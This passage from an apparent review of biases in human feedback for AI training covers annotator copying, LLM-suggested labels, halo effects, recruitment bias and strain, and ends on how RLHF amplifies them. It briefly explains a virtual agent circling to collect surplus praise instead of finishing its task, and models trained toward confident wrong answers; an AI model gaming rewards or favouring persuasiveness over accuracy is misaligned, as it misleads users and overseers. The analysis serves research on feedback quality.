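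Copying also makes poor data look good. Five independent annotators who are each right 70% of the time are unanimous on only 17% of two-choice questions, but their unanimous answers are right 99% of the time. If four of them copy the first, they are unanimous on every question but still right on only 70%. Someone who sees only the labels and assumes the annotators worked independently would be almost certain that every label is right. Common measures of agreement subtract the agreement expected by chance, but not agreement that comes from copying.

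### Labels suggested by a language model

Annotators who never see each other's answers can still make correlated errors if they all see the same suggestion. In *pre-annotation*, a program labels the data first and people correct its labels. Developers do this mainly to save time. *AnnoABSA* (2026), which describes a tool for labelling opinions in reviews, reports that eight people took 24 seconds per example with suggestions from a language model and 35 seconds without. An annotator who accepts a wrong suggestion shows automation bias, and if most annotators accept it, a majority vote can't remove the error.

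In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much suggested labels change the labels that people choose. Their main experiment used 200 passages from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each passage with whichever of 20 themes applied. Some worked unaided, while others saw the themes GPT-4 had chosen, either as text or already highlighted on the screen.

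| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Passages the majority labelled "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The F1 score combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds, with a perfect score of 1. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, but its score rose because the labels treated as correct came from annotators who had seen its answers. The theme "Basing decisions on data" went from the rarest reason people gave for their vaccine decisions to a tie for the second most common, so a health department that relied on the assisted labels could draw a different conclusion about the same conversations. Telling annotators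 that the suggestions came from an AI did little to prevent this influence, since the majority's overlap with GPT-4 was above 80% in every format. The suggestions also didn't save time in this experiment.

Some of the shift may be an improvement, because people choosing among 20 themes overlook some that apply. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a paper on a dataset of texts labelled with speaker attributes, reports that a model found cases human annotators had missed, such as an Italian speaker's complaint that something didn't look vegetarian. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent answer key, so their experiment can't show how many of the 15 additional passages were corrected oversights.

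An experiment with a known answer key tests more directly whether people catch bad suggestions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check greenhouse-gas figures that were presented as an AI's extractions from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in them. People caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could detect only by applying the task's rules, even though the rules appeared on every screen.

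People with more favourable views of AI missed more errors, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. However, nobody did the task without suggestions, so the 31% may reflect the difficulty of the rules as well as deference to the AI.

Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had the same annotators label first unaided and then with suggestions from a language model. Agreement was much higher in the second round, and annotators used and combined the labels differently. Practice could explain some of the increase in agreement, because the assisted round always came second.

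*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2026), a pilot study of video labelling, found a milder effect. Its 18 annotators worked 23% faster with suggestions and agreed more with one another, but their labels matched a human consensus about equally well with and without help. The suggestions seem mainly to have standardised where annotators marked the start and end of each segment. The sample is too small to rule out a modest shift, but the result suggests that annotators can agree more without abandoning their own views.

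### Keeping judgements independent

The most direct remedy is to collect each person's answer before they see anyone else's. When the students behind partitions in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment first wrote their answers on paper, their errors fell from 5.9 to 1.4. When they wrote each answer on a pad and then erased it, errors fell only to 3.9, so some of the benefit probably came from leaving a record that others might see. *WhoSaidIt* treats a model's labels the same way, revealing them only after the annotator has answered. Most of the time that suggestions might save is then lost, because annotators have to do the whole task before they get any help.

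Workers also need to see the full evidence before they first answer, because committing to an answer early protects a well-founded judgement from the crowd but can also entrench a guess. In another of Eickhoff's experiments, workers guessed whether a document was relevant from its age, its length and a meaningless number, then read it and could change their answer. Their final answers were 67% accurate, compared with 81% for workers who saw everything at once.

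Recording people's answers both before and after they see those of others shows how far each person moves towards the group. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015) proposes using these differences when aggregating the answers. Someone who barely moves may know the answer, but may also just be stubborn.

Hiding tallies takes almost no effort, and Eickhoff's results suggest that it can prevent a sizeable loss of accuracy. It doesn't help with misconceptions that annotators already have or pick up from badly written shared instructions. Projects that need machine suggestions for speed can withhold them on a random sample of items and compare how often each label appears with and without suggestions. They can also score a model only against labels from people who never saw its suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues propose showing alternative labels or the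 model's confidence, but they did not test either.

Aggregation methods can allow for correlated errors in labels that have already been collected. Many methods estimate each worker's accuracy but assume that, given the true label, workers err independently. If five workers share a blind spot, these methods treat their labels as five independent pieces of evidence. Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, drop this assumption. Their model divides the items in each true category into hidden subtypes and lets each worker's reliability vary between them. Abusive comments, for instance, might include a sarcastic subtype that many workers misread. On 17 real datasets, their method had the highest average accuracy of the ten they compared.

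A method that corrects for copying among annotators can discount the copied labels, but it can't recover opinions that the annotators never recorded. If four annotators copied a fifth who is right 70% of the time, the best possible correction counts their five labels as one, which is still right only 70% of the time. It's also impossible to tell from the labels alone whether annotators agree because they copied each other or because the answer was obvious. That requires outside information, such as some items with known answers, the order in which people voted, or a sample that they labelled alone.

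## The halo effect in ratings of several qualities

The halo effect occurs when an overall impression or one striking quality influences separate ratings. It can affect even an annotator who works alone and sees no tally or suggested label. Developers often ask for separate ratings of accuracy, clarity and tone so that a model can learn about each. If the annotator enjoys the prose and raises all three ratings, they contain little more than one opinion. The effect can also lower ratings, as when a clumsily written answer loses marks for accuracy.

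### Cadets and a Belgian teacher

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, in a paper on how army officers rated their men. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.64 with ratings of character, 0.58 with leadership and 0.51 with physique. When eight judges rated the cadets, their ratings of general ability as an officer and of the specialised skill of flying correlated at 0.67 on average. Thorndike considered such correlations too high and too even to reflect the men themselves. His argument depends on how closely these qualities are actually correlated, which ratings alone can't show.

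In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) instead ran an experiment in which 118 University of Michigan students watched one of two seven-minute interviews with the same psychology teacher, a Belgian with a marked French accent. In one he was warm and said he enjoyed class discussion, while in the other he was cold and said he set weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, but most who saw the cold version found them irritating. His accent appealed to about half of those who saw the warm version and irritated the overwhelming majority of those who saw the cold one.

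He may have smiled more when he played the warm role. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the interviews without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both. This check didn't cover his accent, which may have been harsher in the cold version, so the result for accent is less secure.

Most of the students whom Nisbett and Wilson asked denied that their liking for the teacher had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version thought the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him. Asking annotators whether an answer's style swayed them is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

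Nisbett and Wilson also distinguish their result from a weaker effect, in which people guess at qualities they know little about. An annotator makes such a guess when they can't check a claim about tax law and trust it because the answer is well organised. The guess may even be sensible if well-organised answers are usually right. The students didn't have to guess about the teacher's face, because they could see it clearly.

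### Leniency, halo and real correlation

*Leniency* is a rater's tendency to rate everything high. A simple formula separates it from halo:

observed rating = true quality on that criterion + leniency + halo weight × overall impression

The overall impression is positive for an answer the rater likes, negative for one she dislikes and zero for one that leaves her indifferent. The halo weight is how strongly that impression affects her rating of each quality.

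Suppose she rates two answers out of ten for accuracy. Both address whether two medicines are safe to take together. One answer is fluent but false, and the other is clumsy but mostly correct. Her leniency is 1 and her halo weight is 0.5.

| | Fluent, false answer | Clumsy, mostly correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 3 | 6 |
| Leniency | +1 | +1 |
| Halo weight × impression | 0.5 × 4 = +2 | 0.5 × −4 = −2 |
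| Observed accuracy rating | 6 | 5 |

Leniency raises both answers' ratings equally, so it can't change their order when the same person rates both. The halo favors the false answer by four points, which is more than the true gap of three, so the false answer comes out ahead. Any halo weight above 0.375 would reverse the order. Hiring more annotators doesn't help if they all enjoy the fluent answer, because they then share the same bias.

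The halo adds the same amount to every criterion, so a rater's scores for different qualities rise and fall together. A true correlation between the qualities has the same effect. *AGORA* (2026), which describes a method for combining ratings by language models, notes that an incoherent summary is often less relevant too. A rater who marks it down on both counts may be accurate.

Ratings alone can't show whether two qualities are truly correlated or only appear so because of a halo. If two qualities are unrelated, but a halo adds as much variation to each rating as the quality itself does, the ratings will correlate at 0.5. They will also correlate at 0.5 if there is no halo and the qualities themselves correlate at 0.5. This is another identifiability problem, like separating β from the scores in the choice model.

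Researchers who study job ratings argued about this for years. *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error in performance ratings* (Solomonson and Lance, 1997) distinguished "true halo", the actual correlation between qualities, from "halo error", the effect of the rater's general impression, and found no relationship between them. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotaped performances in which the actual correlation between qualities varied widely. Only extreme differences in the actual correlation reliably changed the correlation in the ratings. *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research* (Balzer and Sulsky, 1992) found that researchers didn't agree on a definition of halo. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) proposed a moratorium on using measures of halo as outcomes in applied research.

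Recent papers still report halo effects. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), ten AI products' scores on nine dimensions rose and fell almost together, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how consistently a set of items varies together) of 0.98. The paper attributes this to a halo from impressive demonstrations, arguing that products with such different origins shouldn't be equally good at, say, managing memory and supporting protocols. That is plausible, but a company with good engineers may well do both better than its rivals. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, tried to remove the effect of true ability before measuring halo. The same human raters had halo scores of 0.00 to 0.26 when the researchers calibrated the scale on humans alone, and 0.36 to 0.59 when they calibrated it on humans and language models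 together.

### Rating one quality at a time

One way to address the problem is to have people rate the same items in different ways. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, did this with 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles for job applications, all written by crowdworkers. Other workers rated each text from 1 to 5 on coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. In the separate condition, each task covered one criterion, and the researchers released the tasks for different criteria on different days. In the simultaneous condition, workers rated all five criteria at once. Each text received 100 ratings per criterion in each condition, except that reviews in the simultaneous condition received 74.

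Average ratings barely changed, so rating everything at once didn't make workers more lenient. But each worker's ratings of a text became more alike across the criteria.

| | Separate | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews: average rating | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| Reviews: variance across criteria | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Profiles: average rating | 3.43 | 3.45 |
| Profiles: variance across criteria | 0.56 | 0.40 |

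The variance across criteria fell by 37% for reviews and 28% for profiles. Ito and Kashima interpret this as a halo effect. Workers' average ratings of individual texts also spread further apart, as one would expect if an impression pushed all five ratings up or down together.

Some of the fall probably has other causes. Workers who rated everything at once also avoided the extreme grades, and their ratings varied less from text to text (by 21% for reviews and 11% for profiles). Giving mostly 3s and 4s makes ratings more alike even without a halo effect. A worker who rates a review's coherence on Monday and its readability on Tuesday may also be in a different mood on Tuesday, which adds variance unrelated to the text to the separate ratings.

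Ito and Kashima then tried to recover the separate ratings from the simultaneous ones. Their baseline model treats each rating as the sum of the text's general quality, its particular strength or weakness on the criterion, the worker's leniency and a tendency for that criterion to attract high or low ratings, plus random error. They extended it in two ways:

- The *impression* extension gives each worker a personal impression of each text, which shifts all five ratings together. It corresponds to the halo term in the formula above, with the same halo weight for everyone.
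- The *shared variance* extension assumes that the size of the random error for a given worker and text is the same on every criterion.

They fitted the models to the simultaneous ratings of only five to ten workers, and ranked the texts by estimated quality. Then they compared this ranking with the one given by the average of 100 separate ratings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. Averaged over the six crowd sizes, the results were:

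| Model | Reviews: general quality | Reviews: five criteria | Profiles: general quality | Profiles: five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| With impression | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| With shared variance | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| With both | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

Modelling the impression helped a good deal on reviews but hardly on profiles. The results are also unstable. On reviews, the baseline's correlation for general quality was 0.64 with seven workers but only 0.31 with ten, though more workers should help. Ito and Kashima didn't compare their models with a plain average of the workers' ratings, so it isn't clear that a developer needs such a model.

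Ito and Kashima acknowledge that the separate ratings are only an approximate standard. A worker rating only coherence still reads the whole text and may dislike its spelling. Many workers also rated several criteria on different days (169 of the 549 who rated reviews) and may have remembered their earlier opinions. If bad spelling lowers everyone's opinion of a text's coherence, the average of 100 ratings includes that error, and an aggregation model with a perfect score would reproduce it.

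### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

Changing the text while keeping the questions the same gives more direct evidence. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. To catch inattentive workers, they included some outputs that answered a different prompt. These outputs were irrelevant, but their facts were no less true. The researchers had told workers to accept correct but irrelevant information as factual, yet workers marked these outputs as having more factual errors and more self-contradictions. A true correlation between relevance and accuracy is unlikely to explain this, since the same models wrote both sets of outputs.

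In a further experiment, hidden instructions made the models write in different styles. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the three researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 outputs. The figures below exclude the models' refusals to answer.

| Style | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
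| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex and technical | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found more errors in the cautious outputs than in the authoritative ones, but the researchers found errors in 12.5% of the cautious outputs and 24.6% of the authoritative ones. Hosking and colleagues suggest that cautious outputs had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The true difference between the styles is uncertain, because the researchers checked only about 60 outputs in each style, found roughly 6 and 14 faulty ones, and knew what they were testing. However, the gap between crowdworkers and researchers on authoritative outputs is too large to be an accident of sampling.

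Crowdworkers missed most errors even in text written in the ordinary style. They had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but many probably didn't.

Complex wording didn't significantly change how many factual errors crowdworkers reported, but it seemed to make repetition harder for them to notice. They marked repetition in 3.2% of complex outputs, while the researchers marked it in 15.2%.

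A separate group of workers gave each output a single score for overall quality, and another rated its assertiveness. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues caution that the direction of the effect is unclear, because good answers may also seem more assertive. But factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals did, so training a model on such scores could make it more convincing without improving its accuracy.

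### Length, lists and jargon in preference data

A preference comparison records one judgement, with no separate ratings for each quality, so researchers can't look for a halo effect by comparing those ratings. Instead, they look for visible features that preferred answers share.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset that developers use to train reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, annotators chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Estimates of the effect of length are often small, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that longer answers were only slightly more likely to win. The size of such effects also depends on the data. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), the two answers differed in their use of bold and italics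 in 60% of comparisons from a general chatbot arena, but in only 2% of those from PRISM, a dataset of conversations mostly about values and controversial topics.

PRISM participants said what they wanted from an AI model before rating its answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared these statements with 1,396 participants' ratings of 29,347 answers. The survey asked about qualities such as factuality and helpfulness, but not about length, formatting or the language of refusals. Those three were at least as strongly associated with ratings as the features the researchers designed to represent the surveyed qualities. This doesn't prove that people cared more about length than about facts, since a computer can count words exactly but can measure factuality only crudely from the text.

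These correlations do not show that style caused the choice. Longer answers, for example, may win because they contain more information. To separate style from content, Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to rewrite answers so that they differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. Across five features, people's preferences had a slightly negative correlation with the exaggerated style (−0.12 on average). Lists seem to be an exception. Reward models strongly favoured the versions with lists and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, so people must usually have favoured them too.

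Confidence and speed are harder to extract from existing data. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that people may favour answers that sound more confident, have more emojis or arrive faster. It doesn't measure these possible biases.

### Reducing the halo

Listing the criteria separately on one form is the cheapest remedy for the halo effect, but probably the weakest. Hosking and colleagues gave workers separate questions and told them to judge each error on its own, but the workers still penalised irrelevant answers for factual errors. Rating each criterion in a separate session works better but costs more. Ito and Kashima paid two cents for a rating on one criterion and five cents for ratings on all five, so a full set of separate ratings cost twice as much.

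Giving each criterion to a different person prevents one rating from influencing the next, but the text itself can still influence each rater. The workers who overlooked errors in authoritative outputs, for example, weren't the ones who scored overall quality. A developer could also give the fact-checker only a list of the answer's claims. *A Capability Framework* proposes something similar for product evaluations, requiring raters to have separate evidence for each dimension, but doesn't test the idea.

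Questions with known answers can reveal which annotators confuse fluency with truth. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes mixing such questions into the work at a ratio of one to four and telling workers how they did, so the questions both train and test them. If every true answer in the test is also well written, an annotator who judges only the writing gets a perfect score, so the test needs some well-written false answers and some badly written true ones. The paper also warns that the examples chosen for training can introduce their own bias.

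Statistical control leaves the annotators alone and corrects their data afterwards. A developer can add a term for style to the choice model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + γd)))

Here d is the difference in style between the two answers, for example in length, and γ is how much that difference sways people. The scores r then represent quality with the effect of style removed. If d is 1 when only A has a list, and A wins 65.5% of the time when the answers are otherwise equally good, then γ is 0.64.

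The objection is that style can be a real part of quality. A recipe is easier to follow in numbered steps, and a longer answer about medicines may include a warning that the shorter one lacks. If half of the advantage of lists, or 0.32, is deserved, answers with lists should win 58% of the time, and subtracting the full 0.64 penalises them for being useful. Chen and colleagues found that participants who asked for longer answers in their written comments gave length more weight in their ratings, and those who asked for shorter answers gave it less, so length was at least partly something these people wanted.

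The objection is strongest for overall preferences and weakest for ratings of accuracy, since numbered steps can improve a recipe without correcting its oven temperature. Even for accuracy, style can be a useful clue. Hosking and colleagues found fewer factual errors in complex outputs than in simple ones, so removing the effect of complexity from accuracy ratings could make the ratings worse. A rater's overall impression can be a useful clue too. *Is halo helpful?* reports an experiment in which 160 people rated videotaped job performances, and inducing a halo had no significant effect on the accuracy of their ratings. *AGORA* uses correlations between qualities to improve its estimates, by treating a low rating for coherence as evidence of low relevance. This helps if the qualities are actually related, but it spreads the error further if a halo produced the correlation. Before deciding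 whether to remove these effects or use them, a developer needs to check the facts in a sample of answers in each style.

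## Biases in the data that come from who is asked and how

A dataset can be biased even if every annotator works alone, reads carefully and answers honestly. Suppose a comment contains a slang insult that 60% of native English speakers would call abusive, but only 40% of non-native speakers would. Whether a large crowd labels the comment abusive then depends on which group is in the majority, so whoever recruited the crowd has in effect chosen the label, probably without knowing it.

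### Who is recruited

*Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) compared how often different groups of crowd workers called the same Wikipedia comments toxic or aggressive. About ten workers labeled each comment.

| Group | "Toxic" | "Aggressive" |
|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 16.9% | 23.2% |
| Non-native speakers | 11.8% | 16.1% |
| Women | 16.4% | 21.4% |
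| Men | 12.1% | 17.7% |
| Over 30 | 15.1% | 20.9% |
| Under 30 | 12.5% | 17.8% |
| No bachelor's degree | 15.2% | 20.3% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 12.6% | 17.6% |

When Liu and colleagues tested the four traits together, the effects of age, language and gender were mostly significant, but the effect of education never was, so the education gap may come from other traits that correlate with education. The tests can't show which group was right, or whether such differences are errors at all. Liu and colleagues had no true labels and used the majority vote instead, which makes the larger group look more accurate.

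The paper also introduces an aggregation method that first assumes a worker is typical of their groups, then adjusts as the worker's own labels come in. On the toxicity data, a classifier trained this way was 96.2% accurate, compared with 95.8% for a similar method that ignored groups and 79.1% for a majority vote. Nearly all of the improvement over the majority vote therefore came from modelling individual workers.

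Newer data also suggest that a person's traits do little to predict their ratings. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI on a scale from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, and people who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. Yet demographic and psychological traits together explained only 2.3% of the variance.

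An annotator trait that explains little of the variance in ratings can still produce a sizeable bias. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, and a trait that divides annotators into two equal groups explains 2.3% of the variance. The groups' averages are then about nine points apart, and recruiting from only one group would shift the overall average by about four and a half points.

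### Who answers most often

Crowd workers can usually choose how many items to label, so a few prolific workers may strongly influence the result. Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, checked whether prolific workers were also accurate. In two of four datasets they tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.38 between how often workers answered and how often they were right. Some had answered many two-choice questions with about 50% accuracy, the accuracy expected from guessing. The other two datasets showed almost no correlation (0.06 and 0.10).

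Ueda and colleagues tried a correction from causal statistics called *inverse propensity weighting*. The method estimates the probability that a worker answers an item and weights the worker's label by one divided by that probability. A label from a worker who answers 80% of items gets a weight of 1.25, and a label from a worker who answers 5% gets a weight of 20, so one label from the less active worker counts as much as 16 from the more active one.

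With two labels per item, weighting raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 77% to 81% in one of the datasets with a negative correlation, and from 79% to 83% in the other. Weighting two labels can change the result only when the workers disagree, and the result is then the label from the worker who answers less often. With eight labels per item, the gain was about one percentage point in the first dataset and zero in the second.

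Weighting made little difference in the datasets without a correlation, and in simulations it made results worse when the prolific workers were better. A project needs correct answers for some items to tell which situation it is in, and it can also use those answers to measure workers' accuracy directly.

### Which items people see, and who writes them

Li and colleagues generated 62,612 requests, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful. To study disagreement, they chose 150 of these so that about 84% would come from the middle of the range. They criticise other safety datasets for concentrating on clear-cut cases.

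The choice of items affects how reliable annotators seem. Suppose annotators agree on 95% of clear cases and 60% of borderline ones. They will agree on 66% of items if 84% of the dataset is borderline, but on 89% if 84% of it is clear. Developers who discard items because annotators disagree also shift their data towards clear cases, so the model learns less about borderline cases, where guidance is most needed.

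Sometimes annotators write the items themselves, and the shortcuts they take become part of the data. Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, asked crowd workers to write hard multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages and collected 1,225 from 73 workers. They looked for signs of low effort, such as spending little time, copying words from the passage, listing the correct answer first or taking it from the passage's first or last sentence. Workers who showed more of these signs tended to do worse on puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong.

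Models could often answer the questions without seeing all of the material. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, but a model that never saw the passage scored 42%, and one that never saw the question scored 59%. Models given only part of the material generally did better on questions written by workers who took more shortcuts.

Malaviya and colleagues also trained a model on questions by the third of workers who took the most shortcuts, according to a measure that combined the signs. It answered 83.4% of the remaining workers' questions correctly. Models trained on the same number of questions by randomly chosen workers scored 86.9% on the questions left out of their training. This gap probably overstates the harm from training on shortcuts, because the first model was tested only on questions by more careful workers, while the other models' tests also included some easy questions.

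### Answers without opinions

The form of a question can change the answer too. Psychologists have found that people sometimes choose A over B but then give B the higher score. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use findings like this to argue that developers should check whether annotators have preferences at all before combining their answers. They place answers on a spectrum:

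- A *non-attitude* comes from someone who has no opinion but answers because the task requires it.
- A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording.
- A *genuine preference* is a view that the person actually holds, although it may be weak.

They treat failures of the task itself separately, such as when an annotator misreads the instructions.

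People who have no opinion bias the data if they tend to pick, say, the first answer. If they answered at random, their answers would be noise and would average out.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it, swap the order of two answers, or compare a person's ratings of different items that involve the same value. Repeating 5% of the items would add about $250 to a $5,000 project.

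The researchers applied some of these checks to existing ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which one person's ratings of identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

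PluriHarms compared each annotator's ratings of three pairs of requests that differed only in wording. The two ratings in a pair were more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

When a person gives the same thing two very different ratings, at least one of the ratings is a poor guide to any settled view the person has. The person may still have a view, though. They may have been inattentive or changed their mind, or they may have used 50 to mean "fine" on one day and 100 to mean "nothing wrong with it" on another. Ghafouri and colleagues classified the PRISM cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they counted all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. The 44 cases also can't show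 how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

Consistent answers can also be misleading. An annotator could pass all of these checks while taking "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "emotionally supportive".

According to the abstract of PluriHarms, removing the least consistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves the average rating by more than 13 points out of 100. The paper's detailed results support smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

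The researchers simulated labeling by majority vote, with five annotators per vote. Compared with drawing voters from all the annotators, drawing them only from the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%), and drawing them only from the less consistent half flipped 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two percentages.

The researchers also defined consistency unusually, by how widely a person's ratings varied within a theme such as privacy, relative to random sets of the same person's ratings. But PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and severe requests, so a person who rates a mild privacy request at 20 and a severe one at 90 can count as inconsistent for correctly telling them apart. Filtering by this measure might therefore remove some of the most careful annotators. It would also raise the average harm rating, because the more consistent half of annotators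 rated requests as more harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### The state in which people answer

Annotators may judge differently when they are tired or upset. Malaviya and colleagues found no sign that workers took more shortcuts as they wrote more questions, but they had asked each worker to write no more than 32, far fewer than a full-time annotator would handle.

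Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under sustained strain, for instance from distressing material, may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If strain affected 20% of comparisons and made annotators 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer in those comparisons, that answer's overall share would rise by three points, for example from 50% to 53%. Adding annotators who work under the same conditions wouldn't remove this shift, because strain would push their choices in the same direction.

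These numbers are only illustrative. The paper proposes an audit and has no data from people who compare chatbot answers. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and labelers of harmful material, who have reported repeated exposure to violence, heavy workloads and little support. Public sources don't establish whether the same people also compare answers for RLHF, or whether strain changes their choices.

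The proposed pilot study would measure comforting language in three versions of an open model, using 200 prompts that range from grief and loneliness to neutral questions. It would test whether the measurements work, but not whether strained annotators caused any difference, since developers may also train models to be comforting on purpose. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that finding the cause would require data on individual annotators or a controlled experiment, such as one comparing people's ratings under neutral and stressful conditions.

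### Praise and punishment in teaching an agent

People who teach an agent by rewarding or punishing it as it acts tend to reward more than they punish. Thomaz and Breazeal found this, and Knox and Stone later confirmed it, according to *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020).

This surplus of praise can teach an agent to avoid finishing its task. Suppose someone is training a virtual dog to walk to a door three steps away. They give it 2 points for each step towards the door, take away 1 point for each step away, and give it 10 extra points for arriving. Walking straight to the door earns 16 points and ends the lesson.

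The dog could instead circle round four squares, taking two steps towards the door and two steps away on each lap. Each lap earns 2 points (2 × 2 − 2 × 1), so after nine laps the dog has 18 points and can keep going. An agent that maximises its total reward will put off finishing for as long as it can, although the teacher praised only good steps and punished only bad ones. If each step away lost the dog 2 points, a lap would earn nothing and the dog would do best to finish.

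MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues note in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) that earlier researchers often saw such cycles when agents treated human feedback as reward. A system called TAMER chooses the next action it expects the person to rate highest, without adding up future praise, so the dog would step towards the door every time. Preference comparisons avoid surplus praise because they contain no absolute score.

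Another option is to ask for action advice. In a trial by Bignold and colleagues, ten people told an agent what to do and ten others evaluated its actions. Those who gave advice were more accurate and willing to help for longer.

Teachers also judge an action by how well the agent has been doing. MacGlashan and colleagues had crowd workers train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. The researchers had scripted the dog to cross the area, take a detour round it or take the best route in the first two rounds, depending on the group, and to take the detour in the third round for every group. On a scale from −50 to 50, feedback for the first step of the third round averaged +9.8 if the dog had previously crossed the area, −18.3 if it had taken the detour and −10.8 if it had taken the best route. Two of these averages are negative, so people don't always lean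 towards praise.

Such feedback can be understood as a judgement of *advantage*, which is the value of an action minus the value of what the agent usually does. Suppose crossing the area is worth 2, the detour 5 and the best route 8. The detour then deserves +3 if the dog usually crosses the area, but −3 if it usually takes the best route. Once the dog always takes the best route, that route earns 0, so the praise fades. An agent that treats feedback as a fixed score for each action may then lower its estimate of the best route and unlearn it.

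MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH to learn from judgements of advantage, and used it to teach a physical robot five behaviours. Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found that COACH can learn suboptimal behaviour under three types of feedback, including judgements of advantage (*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, 2021). They proved that a modified version converges under all three, which is useful when a new teacher's habits are not yet known.

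## How a bias in feedback becomes a bias in the model

Suppose a chatbot can give either a confident but wrong answer to a question or a hesitant but right one, and three in four annotators prefer the confident answer. If the developer uses RLHF to train the chatbot on these preferences, it may give the wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

### How three in four becomes nearly always

The developer first fits a reward model to the comparisons. With β = 1, the choice model predicts a 75% preference for the confident answer only if that answer scores higher by ln 3, or about 1.1 points. With more data, the estimate stays centred on 1.1, but its standard error falls from about 0.23 points with 100 comparisons to 0.02 with 10,000.

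The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying from the original model. Let τ be the strength of that penalty. The best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the original odds of one answer over another by

exp(score difference / τ)

With τ = 0.2, the odds of the confident answer grow by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. The table shows the effect for preferences of different strengths.

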